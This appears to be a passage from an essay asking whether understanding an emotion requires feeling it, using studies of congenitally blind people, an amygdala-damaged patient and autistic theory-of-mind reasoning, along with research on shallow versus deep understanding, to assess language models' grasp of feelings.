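People born blind are the closest real equivalent to Jackson's Mary, except that they don't know all the facts. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study in which Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people about the colours of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did.

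But the blind participants reasoned about colour much as sighted people did. Both groups expected two stop signs to be the same colour but thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar predictions about objects on an imaginary island, such as a green gem that the islanders used for power, which nobody in either group could have seen or heard of. The knowledge that the blind participants lacked was mostly arbitrary detail. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) also compared 20 blind people with two sighted groups. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, everyone agreed that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

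In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of the same shape, such as a fairy tale book, where many colours help to attract children, and an instruction manual, where they don't. In the table, 1 would mean that the two sides being compared ranked the objects identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

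| Comparison | Number of colours (60 objects) | Difference within each pair (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 and blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Hauptman and colleagues conclude from the first column that GPT-4 doesn't fully capture human judgements. But the column's first two figures compare each person with the average of 40 sighted people, which smooths out individual differences, while the last two compare GPT-4 with one person at a time. The agreement they report within the sighted group (Kendall's *W* of 0.57) implies that two sighted people's judgements would correlate at about (19 × 0.57 − 1)/18 = 0.55. GPT-4 therefore agreed with a sighted person nearly as well as another sighted person would have.

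In the second column, GPT-4 was closer to the blind participants than to the sighted ones, as one might expect, since it too learned about colour from language. With only 30 pairs, the result is suggestive at most.

The participants also explained their answers. A sighted person said that manuals aren't usually colourful "from my experience". A blind person reasoned that a manual would need one colour to be easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen anything, but its estimates were still good. Similarly, a model that says "I know how you feel" without having had the feeling may still have judged it correctly.

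### A woman who rarely seems afraid

In a woman known as S.M., a rare genetic disease destroyed nearly all of both amygdalae, which are structures deep in the brain that help produce fear. In *Fear and the Human Amygdala*, Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues (1995) showed her 39 photographs of faces and asked how strongly each one expressed six emotions. Her ratings of fear in frightened faces were five standard deviations below the average of 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. She also underrated surprise and, to a lesser extent, anger, but her ratings of the other emotions were normal. She enjoyed drawing and had taken a course in it, but when she tried to draw a frightened face, she had trouble recalling what one looks like.

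S.M.'s verbal knowledge of fear was largely intact. The textbook chapter *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress* records that she said frightened people's hearts pound and that they scream and run away. She also grouped "afraid", "scared", "worried", "terrified" and "alarmed" together. But she didn't use this knowledge to protect herself. Muggers robbed her twice in the same car park. Although she had claimed to hate snakes, she asked 15 times to touch one of the larger ones on show, explaining that she was curious.

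S.M.'s trouble recognising fear in faces has a more ordinary explanation than her not feeling fear. This makes her a less clear example than she first seems of someone who can state facts about an emotion but doesn't understand it because she doesn't feel it. *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage*, a follow-up ten years later, reported that she didn't spontaneously look at people's eyes, which carry much of the information about fear. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally. The instruction couldn't have given her a feeling she lacked, but it did direct her attention to the evidence, which is close to what Halpern thinks feelings do for doctors.

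Amygdala damage may not abolish fear. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* points out that S.M. shows a normal range of emotion in company and that half of the reported patients with such damage recognise fear normally. Her case is therefore good evidence that knowing about fear in words is separable from noticing it and acting on it, but it does little to show that anyone has to feel fear to understand it.

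### A longer route to Sally's belief

Some autistic people seem to pass false-belief tests by reasoning out what others see immediately. In *The Role of Age and Verbal Ability in the Theory of Mind Task Performance of Subjects with Autism* (1995), Francesca Happé compared 70 autistic people with 70 typically developing children and 34 people with intellectual disabilities. The typically developing children had an even chance of passing two false-belief tasks once they had the verbal ability of an average four-year-old, while the autistic participants needed that of an average nine-year-old. They may have used language to work out the answer step by step, though better language may also have helped them follow the questions.

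In *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind* (1994), Happé used more natural stories in which people say things they don't literally mean, such as jokes and white lies. Even autistic participants who passed all the standard tests were worse than others at explaining why the characters spoke as they did.

This case differs from the others, in which a feeling was missing, because autistic people have emotions. Some of their difficulty may come from living among people who react differently from them and often misread them too. The missing ability seems to have been a quick, intuitive way of seeing what others think. Slower, deliberate reasoning worked on the Sally-Anne false-belief test but less well on white lies. Language models also tend to do better on false-belief tests when they write out their reasoning, but a similar pattern of scores is weak evidence that they reason in a similar way.

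### From one missing experience to all of them

The patients who felt no pain and the people born blind are good counterexamples to the claim that you can understand an experience only if you have had it. They don't refute the weaker claim that you can understand feelings only if you have had some feelings yourself. David Hume thought that a person who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. Similarly, the bereaved Mary had presumably been lonely and sad before her brother died, and the blind participants knew what it is for something to grab their attention, even if it had never been a colour. A model may have no related experiences to draw on.

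Comparing people can't test the weaker claim, because everyone who has learned a language has also felt something. Language models could test it only if we knew they feel nothing. Anyone who is sure they feel nothing, and accepts that they reason well about feelings, has to give up the claim that such reasoning requires feeling. That person can still say that understanding requires feeling by denying that reasoning well is understanding, but then the requirement comes from how they define the word, and no evidence could count against it.

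Models also have an advantage over all these people because they learn from more testimony. Half of the blind participants didn't call bananas yellow, but Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4, trained on text, correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. Much of what blind people had missed was therefore available in language, but they hadn't come across it often enough.

More testimony doesn't fix everything, because how often people write about something doesn't always match how common it is. Hauptman and colleagues cite smaller language models that call bananas green, apparently because writers mention a banana's colour mostly when it is unusual. The same could happen with emotions, since people write posts about being overwhelmed but seldom about feeling nothing much. This may partly explain why models guessing the missing words in Reddit posts chose "anxious" and "overwhelmed"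 too often.

The patients' difficulty with the video clips suggests that models may have similar trouble. If a model relies only on testimony, it should do worst with events that people rarely describe and with people who show no sign of what they feel. Models did badly at recognising hidden emotions in the FACET test, although strict marking accounts for some of that. The message about 8,000 mg of Tylenol is some evidence against this prediction, since Claude recognised the danger even though the user sounded cheerful. But people write a great deal about overdoses of common painkillers. A fairer test would describe unfamiliar accidents without any reaction, and compare a model's pain ratings with those of people who have felt pain and people who haven't.

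### Shallow and deep understanding

*What does it mean to understand language?*, by Colton Casto and three other cognitive scientists, offers an account of what testimony alone provides. It distinguishes shallow understanding, which uses only patterns in how people use words, from deep understanding, which involves building a mental model of the people, objects and places the words describe. Casto and colleagues propose that a specialised language system in the human brain produces shallow understanding. Deep understanding, on their account, requires "exportation", in which the language system passes information to regions that do other jobs, such as reasoning about minds, finding one's way or seeing faces.

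As evidence that the brain's language system has only a shallow understanding, Casto and colleagues note that it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about Sally taking her dog to the park. It seems to register that the words fit together, but not whether they make sense. Severe damage to the system can also leave a person's grasp of concepts intact. In their words, the language system "only knows how people talk about" things. Deflationists say nearly the same of language models, and Casto and colleagues give GPT-2 and similar early models as the clearest examples of shallow understanding.

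Their proposal gives less support to the view that understanding an emotion requires feeling it. They mention regions that process emotion only as possible contributors to deep understanding, and their clearest case is the region for thinking about beliefs. They also cite a study in which people understood descriptions of motion without activating the brain's visual motion areas. If someone can understand "the ball rolled away" without re-creating the sight of it, perhaps they can understand "she was relieved" without re-creating the relief.

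Casto and colleagues acknowledge that strong evidence for exportation covers very few brain systems so far. They also note that a region might become active while a reader tries and fails to picture what a muddled sentence describes, so its activity doesn't prove deep understanding. And researchers have no agreed way to measure from behaviour how deeply someone has understood.

It is hard to say what would count as exportation in a language model, because a model has no separate language system with a brain around it. Attaching other components, such as a vision model or a program for reasoning about beliefs, might count. But Casto and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained only on text develop specialised parts for language and for other kinds of thinking, and they leave open whether deep understanding requires added components. Studies conflict on what such models learn about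 the senses. In one, models without sensory training captured the more abstract features of human concepts but not the sensory and motor ones. In another, models predicted how people judge sensory qualities such as colour, pitch and taste.

Their two definitions can also conflict. They define shallow understanding partly by its source (patterns of language use alone) and deep understanding by its product (a mental model of a situation). The small model that learned Othello was trained only on lists of moves, yet it built a record of the board and used it. Its understanding was therefore shallow judged by its source but deep judged by its product, at least for Othello. A sceptic who says that text-trained models can have only shallow understanding is relying on the source, and would have to explain why the source matters once a model has the right product.

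We can look for that product by adapting their standards for brain research, which require a region that does a specific job, that researchers have located separately in each person, and that responds to language about as strongly as to its other inputs. The heads that Sahin and colleagues found in Qwen partly meet these standards, since they worked for Python lists as well as beliefs. But their job is rather general, and the model received everything as text.

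Researchers could study relief by showing a model that takes both video and text silent clips of people after a narrow escape or a phone call from a hospital, and finding the components that respond. They could then check whether the same components become active when the model reads about a clear biopsy, and whether disabling them makes the model worse at predicting who will be relieved but no worse at predicting who will be proud. If so, the model would be connecting the word "relief" to something it can also recognise without words. Similarly, a therapist who has never been afraid of birds can recognise that fear when she sees a client flinch at a pigeon.
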